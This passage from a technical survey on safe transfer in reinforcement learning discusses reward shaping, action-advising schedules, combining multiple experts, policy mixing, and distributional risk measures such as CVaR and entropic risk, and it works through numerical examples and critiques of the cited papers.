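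The scale of the advisor's values matters too. Müller and Kudenko show that the potential has to stay below the reward for reaching the goal, apart from a small adjustment for the starting estimates. Lowering the goal's bonus can break this rule. In the lava grid, the cell above the goal had a value of 49. If the goal adds 40 instead of 50, the last move earns 39, and shaping turns that into 39 − 49 = −10, so the learner's first success looks like a failure. In their 2026 method, Müller and Kudenko cap the potential at 0.9 for a goal with a reward of 1.

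Müller and Kudenko also claim there that inaccurate judgements from the image model can only reduce the gain in learning speed, not lead to a worse policy. In theory, the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but their 2025 experiments show that a learner may not reach it. In Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they based the potential on the pole's angle. Agents learned faster when the potentials were raised or left unshifted, but scored close to zero throughout when the potentials were lowered. An agent without shaping learned the task well.

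### Turning an old policy into reward

When only the advisor's policy is available, Brys and colleagues define an advice reward that is 1 if the learner takes the action that policy would take, and 0 otherwise. Using this reward directly as a potential works poorly because two advised actions in a row give an extra reward of γ × 1 − 1, which is zero or slightly negative, so the learner gets no extra reward for continuing to follow the advice.

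They therefore use a method from Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. A second value function learns alongside the main one, from the advice reward R† with its sign reversed:

Φ(s, a) = E[−R† + γΦ(s′, a′)]

Rearranging gives E[γΦ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = E[R†], so once Φ has converged, the shaping reward equals the advice reward on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that any reward could guide a learner this way without changing the best policy.

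But a learner that receives R + R† on average, and acts on the estimates it learns from those rewards, will look for the best policy for R + R†. Suppose that entering B in the small task carries a penalty of 0.2. Under R alone, the detour is then better than the short route through B, at 0.81 against 0.70. Both moves of the short route agree with the old policy, so R† adds 1 + 0.9 and raises its total to 2.60. Only the last two moves of the detour agree with the old policy, so its total rises to just 2.52, and the learner ends up going through B.

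Adding Φ back when choosing an action would restore the correct ranking of actions. But it would also cancel the advice, because Φ is the negative of the value of all future advice rewards.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), by Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues including Harutyunyan, exposed the flaw. Their alternative, explicit shaping, trains the main Q on the task's own reward and keeps the advice in a separate value function. The learner chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two, and the weight on the advice falls to zero during training, so the final policy depends only on the task's reward. Bad advice can still cause accidents while its weight is high.

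The flaw affects the guarantee, but the experiments by Brys and colleagues are still useful evidence about learning speed. They compared shaping with a method that follows the old policy directly, all the time at first and less often after each episode. In one test, a car that had learned to climb out of a two-dimensional valley had to climb out of a three-dimensional one. After only 25 episodes of source training, the old policy was poor. Following it directly made the learner worse than starting from scratch, but shaping still sped up learning. After 100 episodes of source training, following the old policy directly gave a large head start that soon faded, while shaping again improved learning but without the head start.

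Using the advisor's values directly worked better than shaping in Cart Pole when the pole became ten times heavier and the old policy was fairly good. Shaping needed about 600 episodes to catch up. The learner receives a shaping reward only after a move, so the advice takes time to have an effect.

The third test is the closest to a safety problem. An agent controlling the game character Mario first learned a level without enemies, then played the same level with them. The learner's input included the nearest enemy, but the old policy's did not, so the old policy gave the same advice whether or not an enemy stood in the way. Both forms of transfer sped up learning. With the better old policy, shaping also reached a higher final score than learning from scratch.

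Brys and colleagues attribute the higher final score to the learner receiving an incomplete description of the game. Given the flaw, shaping may instead have changed which policy the learner was converging on. The score also combines injuries and deaths with coins and progress, so it does not show whether Mario got hurt less often.

### Shaping a safety policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a task policy together with a backup policy whose only aim is to avoid breaking a safety rule, and applies shaping directly to the backup policy. If the estimated risk of an action is too high, the system takes the backup policy's action instead. The backup policy also determines which actions count as too risky, so a mistake in it affects the whole system.

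In one gridworld, Goodall and Belardinelli added shaping to the backup policy's cost, using potentials that came from the safety rule rather than from an advisor. One version gave higher potentials to situations closer to a violation, so that approaching a violation was penalised more. This slightly destabilised learning, and the system settled on a suboptimal result. Another version based the potentials on the number of steps needed to return to the rule's initial condition, which made learning more stable and led to the best result.

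The differences were larger with a simpler algorithm that subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. There, the first version produced a safe policy that earned no reward, while the second improved both safety and reward.

A mismatch in discounting may explain part of the problem. A violation counts in full for the backup policy however late it happens, but the published shaping formula includes a discount factor, γ. If γ is below 1, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and every step lowers the total cost by (1 − γ) times the potential. This favours staying close to a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli do not test this explanation, and it cannot fully explain the problem because the second version has the same mismatch.

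The second version also gives violations an infinite potential, which the invariance proof does not allow. Its success is therefore weak evidence for strict potential-based shaping.

### Changing the best policy on purpose

Sometimes the target reward leaves out a harm, and the best policy ought to change. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, consider an agent that shares its surroundings with others, who act after it has finished. When its episode ends in state s′, they add

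γ α V(s′)

to its last reward. V is the return that the others can expect from that state, and the "caring coefficient" α sets how much it counts. If the agent is unsure whose values apply, V can be an average over several candidates or the worst of them. Another version caps V at its level in the initial state, so that the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains nothing for helping them.

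This is close to potential-based shaping, except that the potential is deliberately not set to zero at the end of the episode. With αV as the potential, the extra rewards add up to γᵀαV(s_T) − αV(s₀). The first term is the bonus that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add, and the second is the same for every policy. So the same value function can speed up learning or change what the agent learns to do, depending on whether the engineer sets its final value to zero.

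The experiments took place in a simulated kitchen and compared the method with a version that uses the acting agent's own values for the next agent's task. The first number in each table cell is how many extra steps the acting agent took, and the second is how many extra steps the next agent needed. A negative second number means the next agent saved steps.

| Kitchen task | No added values | Acting agent's own values | Next agent's values |
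|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: close the fridge | 0; next agent cannot finish | 1; 0 | 1; 0 |
| Peanut: clean up for an agent with an allergy | 0; next agent cannot finish | 1; next agent cannot finish | 2; 0 |
| Salt: return the shaker to a shelf | 0; next agent cannot finish | 1; 1 | 1; 0 |
| Cookies: preheat the oven | 0; 0 | 1; −2 | 1; −2 |

The peanut task shows why it matters whose values the agent uses. The acting agent has no allergy, so by its own values a one-step clean is enough. It disinfects the kitchen, which takes two steps, only when it uses the next agent's values.

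A larger caring coefficient does not always help. In another grid, agents needed a shared key to build a box. With a coefficient of zero, the first agent left with the key and the second could not work. With a small coefficient, the first agent returned the key, with little or no loss of its own reward. With a large coefficient, it also carried materials for the second agent, and the two agents' average reward fell.

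The added reward can also give the agent a reason never to finish, if finishing brings a penalty for the harm it has done. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with the average version of V if every move has a negative reward, rewards are not discounted and some policy is certain to finish.

The method has no safeguard against wrong values. It makes the advisor's values part of the goal, so more training makes the agent better at pursuing a goal that includes any errors in them. With potential-based shaping, a learner can eventually overcome a bad advisor because the target reward still determines which policy is best. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that inaccurate values could lead to harmful behaviour, but in most of their experiments the acting agent had access to the others' exact values.

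## Deciding when to follow an advisor and how to combine several

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but bad advice can still cause accidents while the learner trains. The risk is greater when the advisor picks actions directly, because the learner then carries out any bad advice. An engineer can limit the harm by choosing where the advisor gives advice, how much that advice counts and when it stops.

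### Which states call for advice

Many methods give the advisor a budget, which caps the number of times it can advise. Fachantidis and colleagues describe a common way to spend it, called importance advising. The advisor names its best action only in states where

Q_max − Q_min > t

Q_max and Q_min are the advisor's values for the best and worst actions in that state, and t is a threshold. The table applies the rule to two cells of the original lava grid, with t = 10.

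| Cell | Best action | Worst action | Gap | Advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last slippery cell | Right, 47.51 | Down, −1 | 48.51 | Yes |
| Second cell of the top row | Right, 45 | Left, 43 | 2 | No |

On the edge route, the start and the three slippery cells exceed the threshold, so an episode uses four pieces of advice and a budget of 100 lasts about 25 episodes.

All these values come from the source task, so a new danger does not raise the gap. In the altered grid, where the lava is one row higher, moving down from the second cell of the top row ends in lava, and the true gap in that cell is about 44.6. The advisor's gap is still 2, so it gives no advice. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the advisor assigns the fatal move a value of 43.57, slightly above that of the harmless move to the left.

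A variant called mistake correcting saves advice budget by advising only when the learner is about to choose a different action from the advisor's. The learner has to announce each move beforehand, which Fachantidis and colleagues consider unrealistic for a human player. Another method trains the advisor to decide when to give advice, with extra reward when the learner reaches its goal in few steps. This reward encourages fast but not necessarily safe learning.

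Fachantidis and colleagues assume that the advisor and the learner have the same rewards and goals, so it makes sense to ask only where advice matters most. When the tasks differ, the engineer also needs to know whether the advice is still correct.

### Checking whether the advice still holds

Introspective Action Advising, the method of Campbell and colleagues, tests this in each state:

1. Copy the advisor's value function. Call the original V_old and the copy V_new.
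2. Let the learner act alone for a set number of steps, the burn-in, while V_new trains on the returns from the target task.
3. After the burn-in, let the advisor choose the action in a state s only if |V_new(s) − V_old(s)| ≤ ε, where ε is a tolerance.
4. Make advice less likely as training continues, even where the two values agree.

V_new should estimate how well the advisor's policy would do in the target task. Since the learner makes many of the moves, the method weights each one according to how likely the advisor was to make it. Campbell and colleagues start V_new from a copy because they expect it to become accurate sooner than an estimate learned from scratch.

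In one experiment, an advisor had learned to reach a goal in four connected rooms without doors, but the learner had to fetch a key to open a locked door. The advisor kept advising it to head for the door, and in the episode that Campbell and colleagues show, the method withheld this advice until the learner had the key. The method raised reward by 66% over learning from scratch, compared with 48% when advice became rarer over time but did not have to pass the method's test.

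Campbell and colleagues also transferred an advisor from the Atari game Air Raid to ten other games. Their method improved the score in nine games and lowered it by 10% in the other. Fading advice without the test improved the score in seven games, and its worst result was a 48% loss. Its median gain was slightly higher, at 5.4% against 4.6%. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they tried up to three tolerances and reported the best result. Even so, the test seems more useful for preventing large losses in score than for speeding up typical learning.

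Preventing accidents is harder, because the method detects a change only after the learner has experienced its effects. In the Atari experiments, the learner had no advice during the 500,000-step burn-in. In the game Carnival, scores fell when advice began. Campbell and colleagues suggest that V_new was not yet accurate, or that the advice had led the learner into situations where V_new had little training.

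A longer burn-in does not fully solve this. V_new starts out equal to V_old, so if the values are stored in a table, every state the learner has never visited passes the test. Suppose V_old is 45 in some cell, and the advised move now ends in lava with a return of −1. If each visit corrects V_new by a tenth of its error, the first fall lowers it to 40.4. With a tolerance of 5, the cell still passes, and the advisor can send the learner into the lava again. A second fall lowers V_new to about 36.3, and the advice stops. Two falls may be acceptable in a video game, but not where a single one injures someone.

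The test can also miss a danger that the learner has experienced many times. In the lava grid, doubling the slip probability nearly doubles the falls but lowers V at the start by only 1.39, so a test with a tolerance of 2 would still accept the old advice. If the target task adds a separate cost and leaves the rewards unchanged, V does not change. An engineer could run the same comparison on expected cost, but it would have the same delay.

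### Learning which expert to trust

A learner with several advisors can compare their predictions with the returns it collects. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts*, do this for experts that each supply a potential, Φᵢ(s). The learner uses a weighted average of these potentials for reward shaping. Each expert's weight is αᵢ/α₀, where αᵢ is a positive number assigned to that expert and α₀ is the sum of these numbers.

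After each episode, the method checks how well each expert predicted the return from every state the learner visited. It treats Φᵢ(s) as the centre of a bell curve, and the height of the curve at the observed return is the evidence eᵢ. All experts share the same spread, estimated from the returns so far. A return then adds one unit of credit, which the experts share in proportion to αᵢeᵢ:

new weight = (αᵢ + pᵢ) / (α₀ + 1), where pᵢ = αᵢeᵢ / Σ αⱼeⱼ

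For example, take two experts with α = 1 each and a spread of 5. The learner gets a return of 44 from a state that expert A valued at 42 and expert B at 34. The evidence is 0.923 for A and 0.135 for B, up to a common factor, so A gets 0.872 of the credit and B 0.128. A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.624.

Exact Bayesian updating would become too complicated as returns accumulate, so Gimelfarb and colleagues replace the result of each update with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of weights that add up to 1. They choose the Dirichlet distribution that matches the new average weights and the spread of one weight. The computation per update grows only in proportion to the number of experts.

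A weighted average of potentials still gives each state a score, so it is also a potential and leaves the best policies unchanged. The weights stay fixed within an episode, so the shaping terms still cancel.

Gimelfarb and colleagues tested five experts on a 5-by-5 grid where the agent had to collect flags in order. The experts were the optimal values, a reasonable guess, zero everywhere, random numbers and the optimal values with their sign reversed. With each of three learning algorithms, the method gave most of the weight to the optimal values, and the agent did nearly as well as it would have with them alone. In Cart Pole, the method was also tested with a pre-trained network whose estimates were biased and noisy.

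The grid may have been an easy test. Every move lost the learner a point, so returns were negative, and they were very low until it found a short route. Only the optimal values and the reasonable guess were low throughout, so poor early returns would have favoured them anyway. In a task with positive rewards, poor early returns could instead favour an expert that is too pessimistic.

One reviewer on NIPS's peer-review page, *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts* (2018), asked what would happen if there were no good expert, or nine bad ones and one good one. The reviewer also pointed out that the learner never chooses actions to find out which expert is right. Gimelfarb and colleagues later reported in the notes to their software, *Bayesian Reward Shaping Ensemble Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that they had fixed a "critical error" in the order of the calculations behind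 the weight update. It is unclear whether the error affected the published results.

The main safety weakness is that each expert has a single weight for the whole task. Suppose one expert predicts returns accurately everywhere except at a rare trap, while another is slightly wrong everywhere but accounts for the trap. Almost every return shifts weight towards the first expert, so the mixed potential barely steers the learner away from the trap. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest separate weights for different states, which would take more memory. Even then, the learner would have to collect returns near the trap before the weights there could change.

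### Letting experts vote

Averaging can also make opposing potentials cancel each other out, as Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014) point out in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*. They instead train a separate Q for each potential, all from the same experience, and rank the actions by each Q. With three actions, the highest-ranked action in each ranking gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0. The agent chooses the action with the most total points.

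The test task was a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One potential rewarded moving right, which helps at first but not when the car needs to back up. Another rewarded height. The table shows the average reward per episode, with 1 point deducted for each step.

| Method | Early in training | Late in training | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −785 | −185 | −336 |
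| Moving right | −379 | −290 | −310 |
| Height | −594 | −182 | −283 |
| Vote of both potentials | −331 | −180 | −211 |

Voting also removes the need to tune the scale of each potential. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015), in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, gave each of three potentials five scales, from 1 to 10,000. Voting among these did as well as voting among potentials with carefully tuned scales.

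But voting ignores scale, so it also ignores how serious a warning is. Suppose two experts value the edge route in the lava grid at 42.57 and the detour at 42, while a third agrees about the detour but values the edge route at −50. The edge route wins the vote two to one, but averaging would give it 11.7 and favour the detour. If the third expert is wrong, voting is the better choice, because one large error cannot outweigh the other two experts.

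Voting protects against errors only if the experts do not share them. If five experts are scaled copies of one advisor's values, they can all cast the same wrong vote, at least until experience in the target task corrects them. Harutyunyan and colleagues expect a simple vote to work less well when only a few potentials are useful.

In these experiments, the agent moved at random during training instead of following the vote, apart from short test runs. It updated its Q-values from what happened. An engineer could replace the random moves with a safe exploratory policy, as Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest, so that bad advice could not cause accidents in training. But the final vote could still be wrong near any hazards that the safe policy avoided.

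### Mixing policies instead of values

Shaping rewards or penalises a move only after the learner has made it. Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019), in *The Actor-Advisor*, argue that advice on the policy itself can prevent a bad move. They multiply the learner's probability for each action by the advisor's, then rescale the results to add up to 1:

π(a) = π_L(a) π_E(a) / Σ π_L(b) π_E(b)

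Here π_L is the learner's policy, π_E is the advice, and the sum runs over all actions b. The learner trains on the mixed policy and also uses it to choose its moves. If the advice is the same for every action, it has no effect.

If the advisor is completely certain, the learner can take only the advised action, and Plisnier and colleagues show that the learner's own policy then receives no updates in that state. Complete certainty therefore suits a backup policy that engineers trust. In one experiment, such a policy turned a simulated robot away from the edge of a table. The robot's own policy learned nothing in the states where the backup acted, so removing the backup later could be dangerous.

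For transfer, Plisnier and colleagues soften the advice by adding 1 to each of the advisor's probabilities. An action the advisor is sure about gets a factor of 2, and the others get 1. With four actions and an untrained learner, the advised action has a 40% probability and the others have 20% each. If the advice is wrong, the learner can outweigh it by making another action more than twice as likely as the advised one. Without the added 1, an advisor that is 99.7% sure would leave each other action a 0.1% chance, and an untrained learner would need about 1,000 visits on average to try a particular one.

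The test of softened advice used two versions of a five-room grid that differed only in the position of two doors on the way to the goal. The advisor trained on one grid until it was almost certain of every move, and the learner then trained on the other. With the softened advice, the learner learned much faster than an agent starting from scratch. An agent that continued training from the old policy struggled to adjust to the new doors. The test shows that a learner can overcome some confident errors, but a wrong turn in this grid only wastes time. At a hazard, softened advice would still double the odds of a fatal move.

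Plisnier and colleagues soften the advice equally everywhere. Centa and Preux (2023), in *Soft Action Priors*, learn a separate weight for each state. In the simplest version of their method, the learner gets an extra reward of

ω(s) log π₀(a | s)

where π₀ is the advisor's policy and ω(s) is a weight between 0 and 1. If the advisor gives an action a probability of 0.001, taking it costs the learner 6.9 at full weight and 2.1 at a weight of 0.3. The method adjusts the weights so that the advisor's preferences fit the rewards and values the learner observes. These extra rewards do not cancel along a path as potential-based rewards do, so confident bad advice can change which policy is best while its weight is above zero.

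Centa and Preux tested the method on 1,000 random grids. They reversed well-trained advisors' preferences in three, five or ten important states, mostly close to the best route. Reversing just three states made standard imitation methods worse than learning without advice. The methods with learned weights still beat learning without advice in that case, and were much more robust with five or ten reversed states.

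The weights fell where the advice was wrong, but not to zero. With three reversed states, the average weight was 0.298 in those states and 0.432 elsewhere. With ten reversed states, the averages were 0.308 and 0.461. Weights in rarely visited states stayed close to their starting value of 0.5, so the learner may rely on the advisor most in states where the learner has the least evidence. Starting the weights near zero would reduce that risk but also weaken good advice early in training.

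In these grids, the advisor and learner faced the same task, so the experiment shows how the method performs with an imperfect advisor but not how it handles a new hazard. Centa and Preux also tested simulated robots and found that using learned weights gave better results than learning without advice in four of five environments. They measured returns and learning speed but did not measure accidents.

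### Withdrawing advice

Advice that never stops can prevent the learner from finding a better policy. In Campbell and colleagues' grid with the locked door, a learner that followed the advisor at every step never learned a useful policy. When advice became rarer over time, the learner could find the key on its own and still benefit from advice elsewhere.

Schedules like this reduce advice according to the number of steps, regardless of what the learner has learned. Suppose the chance of advice starts at 100% and is multiplied by 0.99999 at each step. After 100,000 steps it is down to 37%. A learner that passes a certain hazard once every 10,000 steps will have met it only ten times by then, and may still need the advisor's warning. Budgets create a similar problem, because frequent advice in ordinary states can use up the budget before the learner reaches a rare danger.

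Withdrawing recommendations and warnings separately may therefore be safer. Recommendations can fade on a schedule, because the learner needs freedom to improve on them. A warning should stay until evidence shows that the learner avoids the danger without it, or that the danger does not exist in the target task. Engineers can gather that evidence in a simulator, or by recording what the learner would have done each time the advisor steps in.

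## Passing a distribution of returns instead of an average

An advisor's values are usually average returns, which can hide a small chance of a very bad outcome. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions that both end the episode. The safe action always returns 5, while the risky action returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1. The risky action has the higher mean, 6 rather than 5, so an advisor that passes on its Q-values recommends it. But in the worst tenth of outcomes, the risky action returns −30 and the safe action still returns 5. The learner can detect this difference only if the advisor passes on the return distribution or a statistic that reflects its lower tail.

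In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning Applied to Robot Soccer Simulation* (2019), Da Silva, Costa and Stone wrote that nobody had yet explored return distributions for transfer learning. Researchers seem to have published little on the topic since.

### How agents learn a distribution

C51, an algorithm by Bellemare and colleagues, learns a histogram of returns for each action. An engineer sets the lowest and highest possible return, and the algorithm places 51 evenly spaced values between them. A neural network gives each value a probability. After a move, the agent takes the next state's histogram, multiplies its values by γ and adds the reward. The results rarely match the 51 values exactly, so the agent splits each probability between the two nearest ones. It then adjusts the network towards this new histogram.

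C51's fixed range can understate large losses in transfer. If the range is −10 to 10, C51 records a return of −30 as −10. The advisor would then describe the risky action as having a 10% chance of losing 10, with a mean return of 8 instead of 6.

The QR-DQN algorithm needs no fixed range. It divides the probability into N equal shares and learns the return at the midpoint of each, called a quantile. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives the quantile levels as (2i − 1)/(2N), for i from 1 to N. With ten quantiles, the lowest is at the 5% level. For the risky action, it is −30 and the other nine are 10. The agent learns each quantile by penalising high and low estimates unequally. At the 5% level, an estimate that is too high is penalised 19 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles where only 5% of returns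 lie below it.

A rare danger may not show up if there are too few quantiles. Suppose an agent crashes once in 1,000 episodes and otherwise gets a return of 10. With four evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at the 12.5% level, so all four are 10 and the crash is missed. At least 500 evenly spaced quantiles are needed to show it.

Implicit quantile networks take the quantile level as an input, so they don't need a fixed set of levels. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) uses them for both reward and cost when moving a policy from simulation to the real world. If levels are sampled evenly from 0 to 1, the average of the predicted returns is the mean return, and a policy that maximises it ignores risk. Sampling only between 0 and 0.1 gives the average of the worst tenth of returns. The network can't predict rare outcomes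 until they have occurred in training.

### Choosing a risk measure

One risk measure that a learner can maximise is CVaR, the average of the worst share α of returns:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du

F⁻¹(u) is the return at quantile level u. The average return over the worst half of the risky action's outcomes is (0.1 × −30 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = 2.

The entropic risk measure uses every outcome but gives bad ones more weight:

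U_β(Z) = (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)]

A negative β makes the learner cautious. As β approaches zero, the measure approaches the mean.

| Risk measure | Safe action | Risky action | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 6 | Risky |
| CVaR, worst half | 5 | 2 | Safe |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 5 | −30 | Safe |
| Entropic, β = −0.01 | 5 | 5.2 | Risky |
| Entropic, β = −0.1 | 5 | −8.5 | Safe |

An advisor that passes on the distribution does not need information about which risk measure the learner will use. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses the same flexibility within one system. It trains a single quantile predictor of harm on data from many simulated settings and can compute different risk measures from that predictor.

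Using the distribution does not always improve performance. Da Silva and colleagues trained simulated footballers with C51 and compared two ways of choosing actions. One took the action with the highest mean return. The other shot only if the chance of a positive return was above one half, applied the same test to passing, and otherwise dribbled. With two attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, the threshold rule scored in about 40% of attempts, while agents using the mean never learned to score consistently. With one attacker against a goalkeeper, using the mean was better, scoring in about 80% of attempts compared with 60% for the threshold rule.

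Risk measures are also harder to apply to a whole episode than to a single choice. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* explains that CVaR depends on the agent's full trajectory, which makes it difficult to break into step-by-step updates. Suppose one episode in ten starts with an accident that lowers the return by 100, and the agent then chooses between the safe and the risky action in every episode. If risk is measured from the start of the episode, the worst tenth consists of the episodes with an accident. They average −95 with the safe action and −94 with the risky one, so the best plan is to take the risky action after an accident. If risk is measured at the moment of choice, the safe action is better by 35.

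The best action therefore depends on what has already happened, not just on the current state. Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément (2025) show in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* that the entropic measure avoids this problem if rewards are not discounted and the task eventually ends. Discounting causes a different problem by shrinking later gains and losses, which makes the learner less cautious about them. With γ = 0.9 and β = −0.1, the learner evaluates a choice 22 moves ahead as if β were about −0.01, and the table shows that it then prefers the risky action.

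The entropic measure also has a practical drawback. Granados and Pacheco note in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* that existing policy-gradient methods for it make unstable, high-variance updates. The exponential is one likely reason, because with β = −0.1, a return of −1,000 contributes e¹⁰⁰, a 44-digit number.

### Using the distribution as a potential

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ normally assigns each state a single number. In *Distributional Reward Shaping*, a four-page conference abstract from 2022, Gimelfarb and colleagues make Φ(s) a random variable with the advisor's return distribution. They prove one theorem about this kind of shaping and discuss where it fails, but report no experiments.

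The theorem covers learners that maximise the mean. It requires the advice to be "independent at each evaluation", which means a fresh random draw every time the learner uses it. Gimelfarb and colleagues subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the distributional Bellman equation. The shaped return is then

Z′(s, a) = Z(s, a) − Φ(s)

and its mean is the mean of Z minus the mean of Φ. The second term is the same for every action in the state, so the actions keep their order and the best policies do not change.

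The abstract contains no numerical examples, so this report adds the calculations below. In this example, the advisor would gamble in the state with the safe and risky actions, so its advice for that state is the risky lottery, which has a mean of 6. Shaping lowers the mean of the risky action from 6 to 0 and that of the safe action from 5 to −1, so the risky action stays ahead by 1. Only the mean of the advice affects this result. A learner that maximises the mean therefore gains nothing from the rest of the distribution, and the random draws make its rewards noisier.

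A cautious learner could use the rest of the distribution, but the theorem does not cover it. The proof would need the risk measure U to satisfy

U(Z′ + Φ) = U(Z′) + U(Φ)

The mean of a sum of returns equals the sum of their means, but most risk measures do not add up this way because two gambles can offset each other. Gimelfarb and colleagues compare this to diversification, and say that shaping can change the best policy if the learner can lower its overall risk by combining its own return with the advice.

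The next table shows the average of the worst tenth of returns for each of the two actions. In the rows where the advice is the lottery, a coin represents whatever determines whether the return is 10 or −30.

| Advice | Safe action | Risky action | Lead of the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −30 | 35 |
| Lottery, same coin as the risky action | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Lottery, separate coin | −5 | −36 | 31 |
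| The number −30 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

With a shared coin, subtracting the advice adds 30 to the learner's return when the coin lands badly and takes away 10 otherwise. The risky action's shaped return is then always 0, so the action no longer looks dangerous. The safe action has no loss to offset, and its shaped return falls to −5 in nine episodes out of ten. A learner that judges actions by the worst tenth of their returns now prefers the risky action, although the real outcomes have not changed.

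Gimelfarb and colleagues point out that rewards or returns from different tasks can be correlated. For example, an advisor and a learner might drive delivery robots in the same town. If each piece of advice comes from the advisor's return on the same day, ice on the roads affects both the advice and the learner's own return.

With a separate coin, the risky action's shaped return is −40 when the action loses and the advice is 10, which happens with probability 0.09. The worst tenth of outcomes consists of these and a further 1% with a return of 0, so it averages −36. The safe action is still ahead, but by 31 instead of 35. This change can reverse a close decision. If the safe action returned −28, it would be better than the risky one by 2 without shaping and worse by 2 with it.

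### Two problems with the conditions

Gimelfarb and colleagues describe two cases in which advice should leave a cautious learner's best policy unchanged. In the first, the learner's return and the advice rise and fall together perfectly, and the learner judges policies by an average over one tail of the distribution. In the second, the return and the advice are independent, and the learner uses the entropic risk measure. Both cases need stronger conditions than the abstract states.

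For perfect dependence, the abstract requires the learner's original return Z to move with the advice Φ. But the proof splits Z into the shaped return Z′ and the advice Φ, so Z′ and Φ must move together. In the shared-coin example, the risky action's return is identical to the advice, and the safe action's return is constant, so it never moves against the advice. Both actions therefore meet the abstract's condition, yet the learner's preference between them reverses. The safe action's shaped return is 5 − Φ, which falls whenever the advice rises, so it breaks the condition the proof needs.

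The corrected condition is very restrictive. If any action in a state has a deterministic return, its shaped return always moves against the advice unless the advice is a single number. The condition therefore fails wherever the learner has a completely safe option and the advice is uncertain.

The abstract's formula for the tail average also uses the highest returns instead of the lowest. This suits insurance, where large numbers are losses, but a cautious learner needs the lowest returns. The choice of tail does not affect the argument, because when two quantities move together, the tail average of their sum equals the sum of their tail averages for either tail.

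For independent advice, the entropic measure preserves the order of actions in a single choice, because the entropic value of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their entropic values. Over several moves, however, the learner uses the advice for a state twice, adding the potential on arrival and subtracting it on departure. The two cancel in ordinary shaping, but generally do not if the learner redraws the advice each time, as the theorem requires.

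Suppose the advice for one state is 10 or −10 with equal probability, and rewards are not discounted. The two draws add 0 half the time, 20 a quarter of the time and −20 a quarter of the time. The average is zero, so a learner that maximises the mean is not affected. An entropic learner with β = −0.1 treats this noise as a loss:

−10 log(0.5 + 0.25 e⁻² + 0.25 e²) ≈ −8.7

The learner would give up to 8.7 of real return to avoid the state, even if nothing bad can happen there. The false penalty would be the same if the advice were 90 or 110, because it depends only on the difference between the draws. For a learner that maximises the average of the worst tenth of its returns, the penalty on an otherwise certain return is 20.

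If the agent uses the same draw when it arrives at a state and when it leaves, the draw's effects on the actual shaped rewards cancel. The learner's estimates may still include the noise, because the standard distributional update treats each reward as independent of the later return, given the next state. To represent the cancellation, the learner would have to treat the draw as part of the state.

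Gimelfarb and colleagues also wrongly claim that the entropic measure always values a sum at least as highly as its parts. With β = −0.1, two copies of the risky lottery on the same coin are worth about −37 together and −17 separately. Their remedy does not depend on this property.

### Applying the learner's risk measure first

The remedy is to apply the learner's own risk measure to the advice and use the result as an ordinary potential:

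φ(s) = U(Φ(s))

This works because adding a fixed amount to every possible return raises the risk measure by that amount. For a learner that considers only the worst tenth of returns, the lottery becomes a potential of −30. Shaping then raises the safe action to 35 and the risky one to 0, which restores the safe action's original lead of 35. There is no random draw, so it does not matter whether the advice and the learner's return depend on the same coin flip.

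The abstract describes the best policy as the one that picks the action with the highest risk value at each step. For CVaR, that policy can differ from the best policy for the whole episode, as the accident example showed.

The potential of −30 preserves the learner's preferences, but it is not good advice. It reflects the advisor's gamble in this state, where the learner could take the safe action and collect 5. It therefore makes moving to this state from elsewhere look bad at first. Gimelfarb and colleagues prove that the ideal potential is the best risk value the learner can reach from each state. With that potential, the best action in a state has a shaped value of zero and every other action has a lower one. Here the ideal potential is 5, so the safe action has a shaped value of 0 and the risky action −35.

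An engineer can get closer to this ideal by passing on a distribution for each action instead of each state. The learner averages the worst tenth of returns for each action and uses the highest average, which is 5 here. In a longer task, an early action can still look dangerous only because the advisor would take risks later.

As with ordinary shaping, the learner cannot tell from a state's potential which of the two actions is dangerous. The risky action looks better than the safe one in nine tries out of ten, and a learner needs ten tries on average to encounter the loss.

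Gimelfarb and colleagues extend the remedy to potentials for actions, which can steer the learner away from a risky action before it has tried it, if the learner adds them back to its own values when choosing an action. If the advice is 5 for the safe action and −30 for the risky one, an untrained learner starts with the safe action. With Q-values as the advice, the numbers would be 5 and 6, and it would start with the risky action.

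The learner itself also has to be cautious. If a learner that maximises the mean receives the potential of −30, its shaped means are 35 for the safe action and 36 for the risky one, so it still chooses the risky action.

### Experiments that share distributions

No published experiment appears to test distributional shaping or this remedy. The closest evidence comes from agents that share distributions in other ways.

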